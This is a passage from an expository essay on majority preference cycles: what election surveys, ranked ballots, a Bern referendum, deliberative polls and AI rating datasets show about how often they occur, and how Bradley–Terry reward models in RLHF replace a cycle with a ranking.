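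The analogy is weaker where people hold absolute moral rules. Someone who thinks that no benefit could justify torture doesn't have continuous preferences, because for them the smallest amount of torture outweighs any improvement elsewhere. If 60% of people hold this view, every policy without torture beats every policy with it, so the top cycle contains no policy that allows torture. The remaining policies could still form cycles. Many people may also hold exactly the same simple position, such as a complete ban, which makes that position more likely to be unbeaten.

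The analogy also depends on whether the set of options is fixed. A hospital choosing among a few existing rules may find that one beats all the others, as equal weights did. An opinion-matching model that can write new rules whenever a user asks for an alternative has options much closer to the unlimited choice that the theorems assume.

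## What surveys and ballots show about cycles in real electorates

The political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982) that majority cycles make "the will of the people" meaningless, because the outcome then depends on who controls the agenda. He concluded that elections can remove bad rulers but can't reveal what the public wants.

Riker supported this with historical cases. The best known is a 1956 bill in the US House of Representatives to help pay for new schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a congressman from New York, proposed an amendment to deny the money to segregated schools. The House adopted the amendment and then rejected the amended bill. A majority therefore preferred the amended bill to the original, and a majority preferred no bill to the amended one. Riker argued that a majority also preferred the original bill to no bill, which would complete a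 cycle. But the House didn't vote on that comparison, so his claim depends on inferences about what each faction wanted. *An empirical example of the Condorcet paradox of voting* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001) describes Riker's analysis of a 1911 Senate amendment as a similar reconstruction.

The political theorist Gerry Mackie disputed the cycles in these cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003). For example, if most members of the House opposed federal aid to schools in either form, then having no bill was the Condorcet winner and there was no cycle. *Trump, Condorcet and Borda* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2016) is sympathetic to Riker but accepts that most of his examples relied on hypotheses about people's preferences rather than hard data. Surveys and ranked ballots are better evidence than voting records, which rarely settle such disputes because legislators vote on only some of the possible pairs of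 options.

### From historical cases to surveys

Regenwetter, Grofman and their co-authors argue in *Behavioral Social Choice* that fears about majority cycles are greatly overstated. They used national election surveys from the United States, Germany and France to calculate what majority preferences random samples of voters would have. The samples rarely contained a cycle. More often, the majority preferences in a sample differed from those in the population, a problem the researchers call misrepresentation.

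In the survey of Germany's 2013 election that Barbaro and Kurella used, 799 people preferred the Christian Democrats to the Social Democrats and 772 preferred the reverse. The Christian Democrats were the Condorcet winner, but the Social Democrats won in about a quarter of the resamples. The majorities still formed a consistent ranking in every resample, so someone using this survey could easily name the wrong winner but would be very unlikely to find a cycle.

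Earlier studies had found cycles more often. Van Deemen (2014), in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet’s paradox*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that the paradox's practical importance was "still unsettled". Song (2021), in *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle*, reports that the review covered 265 elections from studies published between 1955 and 2010. The review is usually cited as finding cycles in 25 of them, or 9.4%.

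That figure is probably too high for ordinary elections. A researcher who finds a cycle has more reason to publish than one who doesn't, and Song notes that almost all the studies looked at only a few elections. Van Deemen also found that the literature had no definition of the paradox that covered even numbers of voters or people who are indifferent between options, so a tie could be mistaken for a cycle.

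### A survey of 253 national elections

Barbaro and Kurella avoided much of this selection problem by examining every suitable election in the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, an international project that asks similar questions after national elections. Their data cover 424,413 respondents and elections from 1996 to 2021, with up to nine parties or candidates in each survey. They left out most American presidential elections because respondents had rated only two candidates.

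None of the 212 parliamentary elections showed a cycle that left it without a Condorcet winner. One of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011, but the evidence for it is weak, since 73.9% of the resamples gave a consistent ranking. With weights for under-represented groups, none of the 10,000 resamples contained a cycle, and the former president Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 96.7% of them.

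They also looked for cycles below the winner. Among about 8,100 sets of three parties or candidates, they found five cycles, or 0.06%. Under impartial culture, the expected rate is 8.8%, or more than 700 cycles.

These results don't prove that cycles never happen. If 1% of parliamentary elections had a cycle, and the elections were independent, a study of 212 would still find none about 12% of the time. Elections in the same country are also likely to resemble each other, so 212 of them provide less information than 212 independent ones would.

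There is also some uncertainty about how robust the individual results are. The article reports that 198 of the parliamentary elections and 34 of the presidential ones had no cycles in any resample, which leaves 21 elections with a cycle in at least one, but the supplement by Barbaro and Kurella lists 28. In six of those 28, including Latvia's in 2018 and Romania's in 2009, more than 5% of the resamples were cyclic. The highest share was 18%, for Peru in 2011, so the discrepancy between the two counts doesn't change the main finding.

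Weighting could make a cycle more or less likely. In Croatia's 2007 election, 1.2% of the resamples were cyclic before weighting and 11.4% were cyclic after. Indifference between parties also affected the results. In Iceland's 2003 election, where many people rated parties equally, about 11% of the resamples were cyclic. This fell to about 2% in the test with random errors, which break ties.

The supplement lists joint winners for two elections, in Slovenia in 1996 and Hong Kong in 2012, apparently because the leading parties tied. Neither election had a Condorcet winner in the strict sense, but a tie isn't a cycle. An adviser choosing between two tied parties can pick either without going against a majority, whereas any choice from a top cycle goes against a majority that prefers another party.

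### Why narrow margins in the Netherlands didn't produce a cycle

The closest three-way contest in the data was the 2017 Dutch election, in which the centrist D66 led the VVD by 15 respondents and the VVD led GroenLinks by 8. Reversing both results would create a cycle, but Barbaro and Kurella point out that only 50 of the 938 respondents, about 5%, ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 third, which is the one ranking that helps to reverse both.

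A simple calculation shows why the balance between opposite rankings matters. In a comparison of three options, someone who ranks them ABC and someone who ranks them CBA disagree about every pair, so they cancel each other out. Let x be the number of people with the ranking ABC minus the number with CBA. Let y be the number with BCA minus the number with ACB, and z the number with CAB minus the number with BAC. The margins are then

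A over B: x − y + z

B over C: x + y − z

C over A: y + z − x

The three majority margins are all positive, and A, B and C form a cycle in this direction, exactly when each of x, y and z is smaller than the sum of the other two. This requires x, y and z to be positive. In the running example, x, y and z are 40, 35 and 25 percentage points, because nobody holds any of the opposite rankings.

The same calculation works for people who rate two options equally if each person counts as one half in each of the two rankings that would break the tie. The table uses this method for the Dutch survey and leaves out the 143 people who had no preference among the three parties.

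| Ranking | People | Opposite ranking | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroenLinks, VVD, D66 | 87 | D66, VVD, GroenLinks | 98.5 | −11.5 |
| VVD, D66, GroenLinks | 202.5 | GroenLinks, D66, VVD | 192.5 | +10 |
| D66, GroenLinks, VVD | 114 | VVD, GroenLinks, D66 | 100.5 | +13.5 |

There is no cycle because the differences don't all have the same sign. If only the first difference changed, it would have to rise from −11.5 to more than 3.5 to create one. This would take 16 more people with exactly the ranking in the first row, the same number as in Barbaro and Kurella's illustration.

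The supplement reports that only 0.01% of the resamples for this election were cyclic. This is hard to reconcile with the rate of about 3% implied by the published counts, but a cycle is unlikely by either estimate.

### Why most electorates don't cycle

Barbaro and Kurella attribute the lack of cycles to ideology. When people judge parties mainly by their closeness on a left-right scale, few put the centrist party last. In the Dutch survey, 125 people put the centrist D66 alone in last place, compared with 268 for the VVD and 250 for GroenLinks. About 80% of respondents had single-peaked preferences, which is the condition in Black's theorem.

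The calculation with opposite rankings shows why that can be enough. Call the three parties Left, Middle and Right. No cycle is possible if both of these are true:

- more people hold the ranking Middle, Right, Left than its opposite, Left, Right, Middle
- more people hold the ranking Middle, Left, Right than its opposite, Right, Left, Middle

One of the three differences is then negative and another is positive, whichever direction the cycle would run. This holds however many people rank the parties from left to right or from right to left. A polarised electorate can therefore have consistent majorities if more people put the middle party first than last in both comparisons. D66 met both conditions, though by small numbers. It came fourth in the actual election with 12% of the vote, so a Condorcet winner need not be many people's first choice.

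To test their explanation more widely, Barbaro and Kurella compared people's ratings of parties with their distance from each party on the left–right scale, and found that people rated more distant parties lower. Their full statistical model, which included distance, accounted for 83% of the variation in ratings, but part of that came from average differences between respondents and between elections. Distance alone accounted for about 51%, so left–right ideology is important but leaves a lot unexplained.

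They also found that for 1,422 of 1,429 parties and candidates, the pattern of first, second and lower places differed significantly from random. This is limited evidence against cycles, because preferences can be far from random and still form one. In the running example, 40% of residents put apprenticeships first, 25% second and 35% third. A survey of 1,700 people would easily distinguish this from an equal split, but the majority preferences still form a cycle.

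In a statistical analysis of the ratings, three underlying dimensions were enough to describe people's preferences in 49% of elections, and two were enough in another 34%. The theorems of Plott and McKelvey don't imply that cycles are likely here, because they concern a choice among all possible policies rather than among a few existing parties.

Desai and Kalandrakis (2022), in *The Core of the Party System*, give an example with five voters and four parties in two dimensions. One party beats each of the other three, and it still does if the voters or parties move slightly. A fifth party in a suitable position would beat the winner, but no such party exists.

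Agreement about who is better or worse can also prevent cycles. Song analysed 1,022 German surveys from 1977 to 2019 in which people rated well-known politicians from −5 to 5. In 41,512 pairs, the two politicians had different median ratings, and the one with the higher median won the majority comparison in all but 213. If the politician with the higher median always won, politicians with different medians could not form a cycle, because the majority results would follow the order of the medians. Song found 206 cycles among 181,579 sets of three politicians, or 0.11%, counting "semi-cycles" as well as full cycles.

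### Ranked ballots

Survey ratings only approximate how people would rank the options. Ranked ballots record those rankings directly, and they have no sampling error because they cover everyone who voted. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) compiles several large collections of ballots to test a new voting method. The averages for the online polls cover only those with a Condorcet winner.

| Elections | Number | Average options | Average voters | No Condorcet winner |
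|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australian states and mayors | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 0 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 9 | 33 | 5,884 (26.4%) |

The American data consist of 510 elections for public office and 28 for officers of the American Psychological Association. The two elections without a Condorcet winner both had a cycle. In a 2021 election for the Minneapolis city council, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. About 10,000 people voted, so the narrowest margin was around 0.15 percentage points. If eight voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had preferred Arab instead, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner.

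The other cycle occurred in a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California. Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Changing the preferences of 24 voters would have made Hutchinson the winner.

These cycles are real, but a very small change in opinion would remove any one of them. By contrast, the narrowest margin in the running example is 20 percentage points. Ballots also have limitations, because voters may rank candidates tactically or leave some out, and how missing rankings are treated could matter when a margin is only 15 votes.

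Some of the 14 Scottish cases may be ties rather than cycles. Todd and Volić applied a method that chooses the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest, and it produced a tie in two of the 14 elections. If those two are not cycles, about 1.1% of the Scottish elections had a cycle. Even if all 14 are cycles, only 16 of the 1,936 public and professional elections, or 0.8%, lacked a Condorcet winner because of a cycle.

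### When there is no winner but also no cycle

The online polls come from a free website where anyone can set up a ranked vote. More than a quarter had no Condorcet winner, but Todd and Volić don't report how many had cycles and how many had ties. Ties should be common in such small groups. If 32 people are each equally likely to prefer either of two options, the chance of an exact tie is 14%. With ten people, it is 25%. A Condorcet winner has to beat every rival, so an option that ties with even one of them doesn't qualify.

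Small groups choosing among many options also produce cycles by chance. Under impartial culture, seven people choosing among eight options have no Condorcet winner 36% of the time. The 26.4% figure is therefore no reason to think a quarter of national majority preferences are cyclic.

Desai and Kalandrakis seem to contradict Barbaro and Kurella, although both pairs used surveys from the same international project. They examined 196 surveys from 56 countries and, in 113 of them, rejected the hypothesis that a Condorcet winner existed. In the published version, Kalandrakis and Desai (2025) use a stricter statistical procedure and report that a winner exists in 13.8% of the surveys and could exist in at most 42.3%.

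The two pairs of researchers define a winner differently. For Barbaro and Kurella, one party beats another if more people prefer it than prefer its rival. Desai and Kalandrakis require at least half of all respondents to prefer it, so indifferent people count against both parties. In the Dutch survey, 342 people preferred D66 to the VVD and 327 preferred the VVD. D66 wins under the first definition but falls far short of the 469 supporters the second requires.

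Many people rate two parties equally, so under this stricter definition there is often no winner even though the majorities don't form a cycle. Some of these equal ratings may not reflect real indifference. Desai and Kalandrakis point out that respondents may rate their favourite party accurately and then give several less-liked parties the same low rating, which makes a strict winner harder to find.

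Their other result is more informative about cycles. They call a party a core party if no rival beats it with the support of more than half of all voters. Every survey had at least one party that could be a core party, and the published version concludes that a core party exists in all of them. The running example would have none, because each policy loses to another that at least 60% of residents prefer. Desai and Kalandrakis's results therefore give no sign of a cycle like this in any of the 196 surveys.

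Having a core party doesn't rule out cycles in which each option wins with the support of less than half of voters. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 40% to 35% with the other 25% indifferent. All three options would be in the core despite the cycle. Barbaro and Kurella's method would detect such a cycle, and they found no robust case.

### Cycles reported in Denmark and the United States

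Barbaro and Kurella identify two earlier studies of national elections that probably found a cycle, one on Denmark in 1994 and the other on the United States in 2016. The most discussed Danish example is in Kurrild-Klitgaard's 2001 article, which reports a cycle in a poll that asked voters to compare possible prime ministers in pairs. Danes vote for parties and don't elect the prime minister directly, so they never faced this choice in an election. Kurrild-Klitgaard later acknowledged that such hypothetical comparisons have "modest empirical relevance". But someone might ask an opinion-matching model quite similar questions, which also need not match any choice on a ballot.

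Potthoff and Munger (2021), in *Condorcet Loser in 2016*, used a national survey in which people rated four candidates in the 2016 US presidential election. They conclude that there may have been no clear Condorcet winner, though the Libertarian candidate, Gary Johnson, may have been one. They are more confident that Donald Trump would have lost to each of the other three. The results leave the Condorcet winner uncertain, but they are not clear evidence of a cycle.

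Pre-election polls provide more direct evidence, though their samples were small. A poll in the spring of 2015 asked 355 Republicans and Republican-leaning voters to compare four possible nominees in pairs. Scott Walker beat Jeb Bush by 46% to 42%, Bush beat Ted Cruz by 49% to 40%, and Cruz beat Walker by 41% to 36%. All three easily beat Chris Christie. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2016) considers a cycle among Republican voters very likely. But none of the three margins in the cycle was statistically significant at the 5% level, so the poll is also consistent with several rankings without a cycle.

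*The cyclical social choice of primary vs. general election candidates* uses polls from early 2016 to suggest that all five leading US presidential candidates from both parties, including Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, may have belonged to one or more cycles. These comparisons are hard to interpret because different groups of people vote in each party's primaries and in the general election. If Republicans decide between Trump and Cruz but the whole country decides between Trump and Clinton, the results can contradict each other even when each group's majority preferences are consistent.

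### How to read a cycle in a model's answers about parties

These rates help in judging whether a cycle is real when it appears in an opinion-matching model's comparisons of parties or candidates. A model that gets 90% of pairs right, with independent errors, produces a false cycle in 9% of the sets of three that have no real cycle. If 0.06% of sets are truly cyclic, as in Barbaro and Kurella's data, only about one in 200 of the cycles in the model's answers would be real.

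Even a model that predicted 99% of pairs correctly would report a false cycle for about 1% of consistent sets, and only about one in 17 of the cycles it reported would be real. A user who finds a cycle among national parties should therefore suspect a model error first, and look for survey data on the three comparisons before concluding that voters have no consistent ranking.

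## Whether the electoral findings hold for policies, values and moral questions

When a model produces a majority cycle among parties or candidates, the most likely explanation is model error. This may not hold for other questions. An election offers a few options that people can usually place from left to right, but a user may ask a model to compare dozens of policies, values or draft answers, and the opinions behind its answers may come from a small panel.

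### What carries over from elections

Some policy options can be ordered as clearly as parties can. Tax rates, speed limits and waiting periods run from low to high, so people's preferences over them are likely to be single-peaked. Ideology can also link people's opinions on different issues. If people who want more money for buses also tend to want more for clinics and schools, spending plans differ mainly in how generous they are, and the public can rank them much as it ranks parties.

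Cycles can be rare even when opinion has more than one dimension. Barbaro and Kurella found almost no cycles, although people's ratings had two or three dimensions in most of the elections they studied.

However, each party in an election combines positions on many issues into one package, and voters can order these packages by their general direction. Policies from different fields often have no such order. Apprenticeships, free buses and longer clinic hours compete for the same money, but none of them is a natural compromise between the other two, so each could be the last choice of a large group. Voters also choose from a fixed list of parties, while a user can keep asking a model for new policies.

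Even if cycles are no more common among policies than among parties, a longer list is more likely to contain one. Five policies contain ten sets of three, so at Barbaro and Kurella's rate of 0.06%, fewer than one list in a hundred would contain a cycle. Twenty policies contain 1,140 sets and would average 0.7 cycles, while 100 policies contain 161,700 sets and would average about 100. The electoral findings are therefore more reassuring for someone choosing among five policies than for someone who wants a full ranking of 100.

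### A referendum that ran in a circle

Most referendums compare one proposal with the existing law, so they can't reveal a cycle. In 1993 the Swiss canton of Bern introduced a type of referendum that can reveal one, because opponents of a new law may propose their own version and voters then choose between each pair of options. *The Marquis de Condorcet goes to Bern* (Bochsler, 2010) analyses one of these votes, from November 2004, that produced a cycle.

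The vote concerned pay rises for the canton's employees. Under the existing system, everyone received an automatic rise each year. The canton's parliament wanted rises to depend on performance. Its opponents proposed a compromise that split the money equally between automatic rises and rewards for performance. All three systems cost the same in total.

| Comparison | Majority choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
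| Parliament's plan or the existing system | Parliament's plan | 51.6% to 48.4% |
| The existing system or the compromise | The existing system | 50.6% to 49.4% |
| The compromise or parliament's plan | The compromise | 51.1% to 48.9% |

More than 200,000 people answered each question. Parliament's plan became law because it was the only reform that beat the existing system, although a majority preferred the compromise to Parliament's plan.

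Voters answered three separate questions, so some may have given cyclic answers. The published results give only the totals for each municipality, so they can't show whether any did. But Bochsler argues that confusion isn't needed to explain the cycle. In 354 of the 389 municipalities, the majorities were consistent. Those 354 cast 89% of the votes, and their combined totals still give the cycle. For confusion to produce the cycle, the confused voters would also have had to make mostly the same mistake, since opposite mistakes cancel out.

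The parties' advice helps to explain how the cycle arose. Right-wing parties recommended ranking parliament's plan first, the existing system second and the compromise last. Left-wing parties recommended the reverse order. These two large blocs mostly cancelled out, so much smaller groups decided the result. If every ballot was consistent, the totals imply that the right's ranking had about 4,900 more supporters than the left's. They also imply that the ranking "existing system, compromise, parliament's plan" had about 3,600 more supporters than its reverse, and that "compromise, parliament's plan, existing system" had about 5,700 more than its reverse. Each of these three margins is smaller than the other two combined, which is the condition for a cycle.

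The right's ranking is odd, because the compromise lies halfway between the other two options and should have been its second choice. Bochsler suspects that the right-wing parties ranked it last strategically, to help parliament's plan win. If about 1,350 voters who chose the existing system over the compromise had voted the other way, the compromise would have been the Condorcet winner. He also considers that some voters may have sincerely ranked it last because they thought a mixed system would combine the weaknesses of both systems.

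If the strategic explanation is right, a model trained on the votes would reproduce a cycle that people's real preferences didn't contain. The sincere explanation would mean that a real cycle can occur even on a question that seems to have a clear middle option. Turnout was only 32.8% and the margins were one to three percentage points, so the majority preferences of the canton's whole adult population might not have formed a cycle. The case shows that a cycle can occur in a large public vote on policy, but a single case is little evidence of how often this happens.

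### Policies and goals before and after discussion

Deliberative Polls provide rankings of policies from ordinary people. The organisers interview a random sample of people, bring them together for a weekend to discuss the issues and question experts, and then interview them again. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) used nine of these polls, in which between 132 and 343 people ranked three to five options. The polls covered 13 issues, including electricity policy in Texas, the future of the British monarchy and whether Australia should become a republic.

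Every issue had a Condorcet winner before and after the discussion, though List and colleagues use the looser definition that allows ties. Thirteen issues are too few to rule out occasional cycles. If one issue in ten had no winner, there would still be a 25% chance that all 13 had one. A cycle at the top was also unlikely on eight of the issues, because more than half of the people with a single favourite chose the same option before the discussion.

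The most relevant results for values come from three of the Texas polls, which also asked people to rank broad goals, such as low cost, environmental quality and meeting everyone's basic need for electricity. At most 45% of the people with a single favourite chose the same goal, and the goals have no obvious order from one extreme to the other. Each poll still had a winner. This is encouraging, but the goals were for a power company, and people may disagree more deeply about moral values.

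List and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether discussion brings preferences closer to being single-peaked. They scored each group by the largest share of people whose rankings fit the same order of options, such as "low, medium, high". Without ties, this score can't fall below 67% for three options, 33% for four or 13% for five. In the two polls with five goals, it was only 24% before the discussion, so a group can have a Condorcet winner even when most people's rankings don't fit a shared order.

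On average, the score rose by 10 percentage points after the discussion. It rose by 14 points on issues that had received little public attention and by 12 points on the energy goals, but barely changed on the three issues people already knew well. The score rose by an average of 15 points among people who did better on a knowledge test at the end, compared with 5 among the others.

An experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, supports the view that the discussion caused the change. Half of the participants discussed the local airport first and then sharing tax revenue between towns, while the other half discussed them in the opposite order. In both groups, preferences on revenue sharing became more single-peaked mostly or entirely while people were discussing that topic.

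First choices became more divided on nine of the 13 issues, so the participants hadn't simply come to agree. List and colleagues suggest that discussion helps people see what a choice is about. For example, they may learn that coal is cheap but dirty, natural gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is cleaner and more expensive still. They can then disagree about how much to pay for clean energy while agreeing on the order of the three sources from dirtiest to cleanest.

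None of this shows that discussion removes cycles, because every issue already had a winner. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness and Coherent Aggregation*, also question the accepted view, using computational evidence to argue that rational discussion doesn't always improve a group's preferences. Discussion had a clearer effect on which option won, as the Condorcet winner changed on eight of the 13 issues in the polls. Someone building an opinion-matching model therefore has to choose whether it should reflect people's first reactions or their views after discussion. On issues like these, that choice seems to affect which policy wins more than it affects whether there is a winner.

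### When criteria take the place of voters

Cycles are much more common in some data that have nothing to do with elections. Boehmer and Schaar (2023), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, gathered 7,582 sets of rankings from sports, music charts and other sources. They call these sets elections, but the "voters" usually aren't people stating their preferences. In the Tour de France data, for example, each stage counts as a voter, and its ranking is the order of the riders by time.

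To compare the sources, Boehmer and Schaar created 500 smaller elections from each of 12 datasets, each with 15 options and 30 votes. A strict Condorcet winner existed in 86% of these elections. Another 8% had only a weak one, an option that tied with at least one rival but lost to none. The remaining 6% must contain a cycle, because every option loses to some other option, and moving repeatedly from an option to one that beats it must eventually lead back to an option already visited.

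The results for cities were very different. Only 37% of these elections had a strict winner, another 28% had a weak one, and the remaining 35% had a cycle that left no winner of either kind. The voters are 12 quality-of-life measures from a website, each ranking 216 cities from best to worst. For every election, Boehmer and Schaar picked 15 cities at random and drew 30 votes from the 12 measures, so the same measure could be counted several times or not at all. All 500 elections come from this one table, so they are closer to one case than to 500 separate ones.

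These measures often conflict. For example, large cities tend to have more healthcare facilities but also more pollution. On average, two votes in an election disagreed on 49 of the 105 pairs of cities. Since some votes were copies of the same measure, two different measures must have disagreed on 54, or 51%. Two random rankings would disagree on about 50%, so the measures agreed no more than random rankings would. In a very large electorate with random rankings, 15 options would have a Condorcet winner about 39% of the time, so the low figure for cities isn't surprising.

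The city data resemble a decision in which each value counts equally and the option that does better on most values wins. They also resemble a population in which each person cares about only one value. But most people care about several, and this can remove a cycle. Suppose three cities have the following scores out of 10.

| Criterion | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 9 | 8 | 2 |
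| Clean air | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Low rents | 7 | 2 | 8 |

If each criterion has one vote, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Now suppose that people vote instead, in three equal groups. Each group gives half the weight to a different criterion and a quarter to each of the other two.

| Group's main concern | City A | City B | City C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 6.50 | 6.75 | 4.25 | B, A, C |
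| Clean air | 4.50 | 7.00 | 5.00 | B, C, A |
| Low rents | 6.00 | 5.25 | 5.75 | A, C, B |

City B now beats both of the others, and A beats C, so the cycle has disappeared. Weighing several values doesn't always remove a cycle, especially if someone can keep adding new options. But the city figures probably overstate the risk of cycles for a population whose members share the same values and differ only in how much weight they give each one.

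Comparisons of AI models raise the same issue. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) ranks models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, using six measures that include accuracy, running time and output length. When three of the measures are treated as voters and the majority decides which model is better, at least one cycle appears in 51 of the subjects. However, the search covered all 20 possible sets of three measures. Even ten models would give 2,400 combinations of three measures and three models per subject, and random rankings would produce about 133 cycles among them. Finding at least one cycle is therefore weak evidence that a particular choice of measures will lead to one.

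### Moral questions

The options in some moral questions have a natural order. A country could allow assisted dying for nobody, for terminally ill people, or for anyone with an incurable illness. Most people who want the strictest rule will presumably prefer the middle one to the most permissive. Rules for choosing between transplant patients have no such order. The risk of a cycle therefore depends more on whether people see the options as points on a common scale than on whether the question is moral.

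The way researchers collect moral judgements can also create false cycles. Some researchers show each person a few pairs of cases and pool the answers. Suppose five yes-or-no features describe each patient, which gives 32 kinds of patient and 496 pairs. If 1,000 people each judge ten pairs, every pair receives about 20 answers. The margin for each pair then has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, so many of the observed majorities could be wrong.

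Using different people for each pair makes this worse. If opinion is evenly split on all three pairs in a set, sampling error will produce a cycle about 25% of the time, compared with about 9% if the same people ranked all three cases. To find out whether moral majorities really form a cycle, researchers should therefore ask many people to rank a few cases rather than spread the questions over hundreds of pairs.

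### People's ratings of AI responses

No one has established how often majority cycles occur in people's ratings of AI responses. When Liu and colleagues mention cycles in real data, they cite Kurrild-Klitgaard's article on possible Danish prime ministers, not a study of ratings used to train models.

Counting cycles requires at least three responses to the same prompt and several people who judge all of them. Many datasets lack this. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that open datasets often have either clear comparisons between responses or several raters for each response, but not both. In some, each rater sees a different set of responses, so researchers can't tell what a majority would prefer.

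*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses larger sets, with 7,497 groups of four responses from an NVIDIA dataset in which people scored each response on several qualities. Four responses are enough for a cycle, but if a researcher treats each quality as a voter, any cycle will show a conflict between qualities, as in the city data, and not necessarily a disagreement between people.

Designers rated four AI-generated designs for each prompt, and *TASTE* (2026) tests directly whether the majority preferences among the four contain a cycle. It compares the number of cycles with the number expected from random ratings. Fewer cycles suggest that the raters share a standard and differ because of random errors, while more suggest that they belong to groups with different but consistent tastes. *TASTE* recommends such checks for every new preference dataset before anyone trains a model on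 it.

Small panels often produce cycles by chance. Suppose three people rank four designs at random. The four designs form four sets of three, and each set has a 5.6% chance of being cyclic, so the average is 0.22 cycles per prompt. Because four designs can contain at most two such cycles, between 11% and 22% of prompts will have at least one. A developer who finds cycles in 15% of prompts therefore has no evidence of real divisions among the raters, and the ratings may contain little shared preference.

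*Close and Sort* (2026) may show how often cycles occur when the options are close. It divides 42 AI systems into six groups of seven with similar ability and uses ratings from ten judges, which are probably AI models themselves. The share of the resulting sets of preferences that were cyclic ranged from 29.5% among the strongest systems to 40.25% among the weakest. Matching the systems by ability makes narrow majorities more likely, so a random selection of systems would probably give fewer cycles. The figures are also weak evidence about public opinion if the judges aren't people.

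Other experiments create cycles on purpose. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) selects three responses so that each is better than the next on a different quality, such as honesty or helpfulness, then tests whether models can learn the cycle. This is a reasonable way to test a training method, but it can't show how often such cycles occur naturally.

### Judging the risk for a particular question

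Someone who has to rely on an opinion-matching model can estimate the risk of a cycle from four features of the question and the data.

| Feature | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Number of options | Three to five | Dozens, or new ones on request |
| Number of respondents | Thousands who represent the population | A panel of three to ten |
| Closeness of majorities | Most majorities above 75% | Several majorities near 50% |
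| Shared structure | In any three options, one is rarely the last choice | In some sets of three, each is the last choice of a large group |

Shared structure deserves the most attention because it affects whether the population has a real cycle. A larger sample protects only against cycles caused by sampling error. Clear majorities also protect against those, but they rule out a real cycle only when they are larger than the majorities in the running example. More options make both kinds of cycle more likely.

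A question about bus fares carries little risk of a cycle. Suppose 2,000 representative residents rank free travel, half-price travel and full-price travel. Half price is the first choice of 30%. Another 27% rank the options from free to full price, and 23% rank them from full price to free. Even if the remaining 20% all put half price last, it would beat free travel with 53% support and full-price travel with 57%. A cycle among the three is therefore impossible, however the remaining residents rank them.

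Suppose seven people compare 20 draft rules for deciding which patients a hospital should treat first. The drafts give different weights to urgency, expected benefit and waiting time, and many are about equally popular. If the seven people's rankings were random, about 86 of the 1,140 sets of three drafts would form cycles. Asking thousands of people would remove most of the cycles that come from chance. But some could remain if the public is divided as in the transplant example, and a user could create more by asking the model for new drafts. The hospital should therefore expect a cycle and decide how to resolve it before seeing which rules it involves.

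## What happens to a cycle when a model is trained on pooled comparisons

Developers often train language models on people's comparisons of responses, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If majority preferences among the responses form a cycle, this training replaces the cycle with a ranking. The ranking can depend on which responses people compared and how the developer processed their choices.

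### From comparisons to a trained model

The developer starts with a language model that can already follow instructions and has it write several responses to each prompt. Labelers then choose the better of two responses, or rank several, in which case the developer usually splits the ranking into pairs. The developer pools all these choices and fits a reward model, which gives each response y a number r(y). The standard method uses the Bradley–Terry formula:

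share who prefer y to z = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The predicted split depends only on the difference between the two rewards. A difference of 0 means an even split, a difference of 1 means that 73% prefer the response with the higher reward, and a difference of 2 means that 88% do. The Luce model gives the same formula for two responses, with e^(r(y)) as the weight of response y. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the labelers' choices most probable.

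Finally, the developer trains the language model to write responses with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If this training works perfectly, the new probability of each response is proportional to

original probability of y × e^(βr(y))

where β is larger if the penalty is weaker. Halpern and colleagues warn that when β is large, even a small difference in reward can greatly change how often the model gives each response.

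### Why a reward model can't represent a cycle

Liu and colleagues define a reward model as capturing majority preferences if it gives the higher reward to the preferred response whenever a majority prefers one response to another. The size of the difference doesn't matter, and neither does the formula that turns rewards into percentages. They prove that, if there are no ties, some reward model can do this if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

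If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, then a score r that matches these preferences must satisfy r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A). No three numbers can satisfy all three conditions.

For the other direction, suppose there is no cycle. If we start with any response and repeatedly move to one that beats the current one, we never return to an earlier response, so we must end at a response that nothing beats. We give that response the highest number, remove it and repeat the process with the rest. Every response then has a higher number than all those it beats.

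The theorem applies only to responses to the same prompt, because a reward model can give the same words different rewards after different prompts. Suppose the city council asks, "Which of the three policies should we fund?" The reward model has to rank apprenticeships, buses and clinics as answers to that question. But "Apprenticeships or buses?" is a different prompt, and so are the other two paired questions, so the reward model can favour the majority's answer to each of them. A trained model could therefore recommend buses in answer to the open question but choose apprenticeships when asked to choose between the two. The answer to the open question doesn't show the cycle, but the cycle may still appear in the answers to the paired questions.

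### The ranking that replaces the cycle

Halpern and colleagues present a theorem showing that, in an idealised case, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda scores. The theorem assumes that the developer knows the true share of people who prefer each response in every pair, draws both responses in each comparison independently from the same distribution, and uses a reward model that can give each response any number, whatever it gives the others. A response's Borda score is its average share of support against a response drawn from that distribution. If the same response comes up twice, it counts as a tie, or 50% support.

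The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, a small change in any one reward can't improve the result. For each response y, this gives the condition

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of the share who prefer y to z

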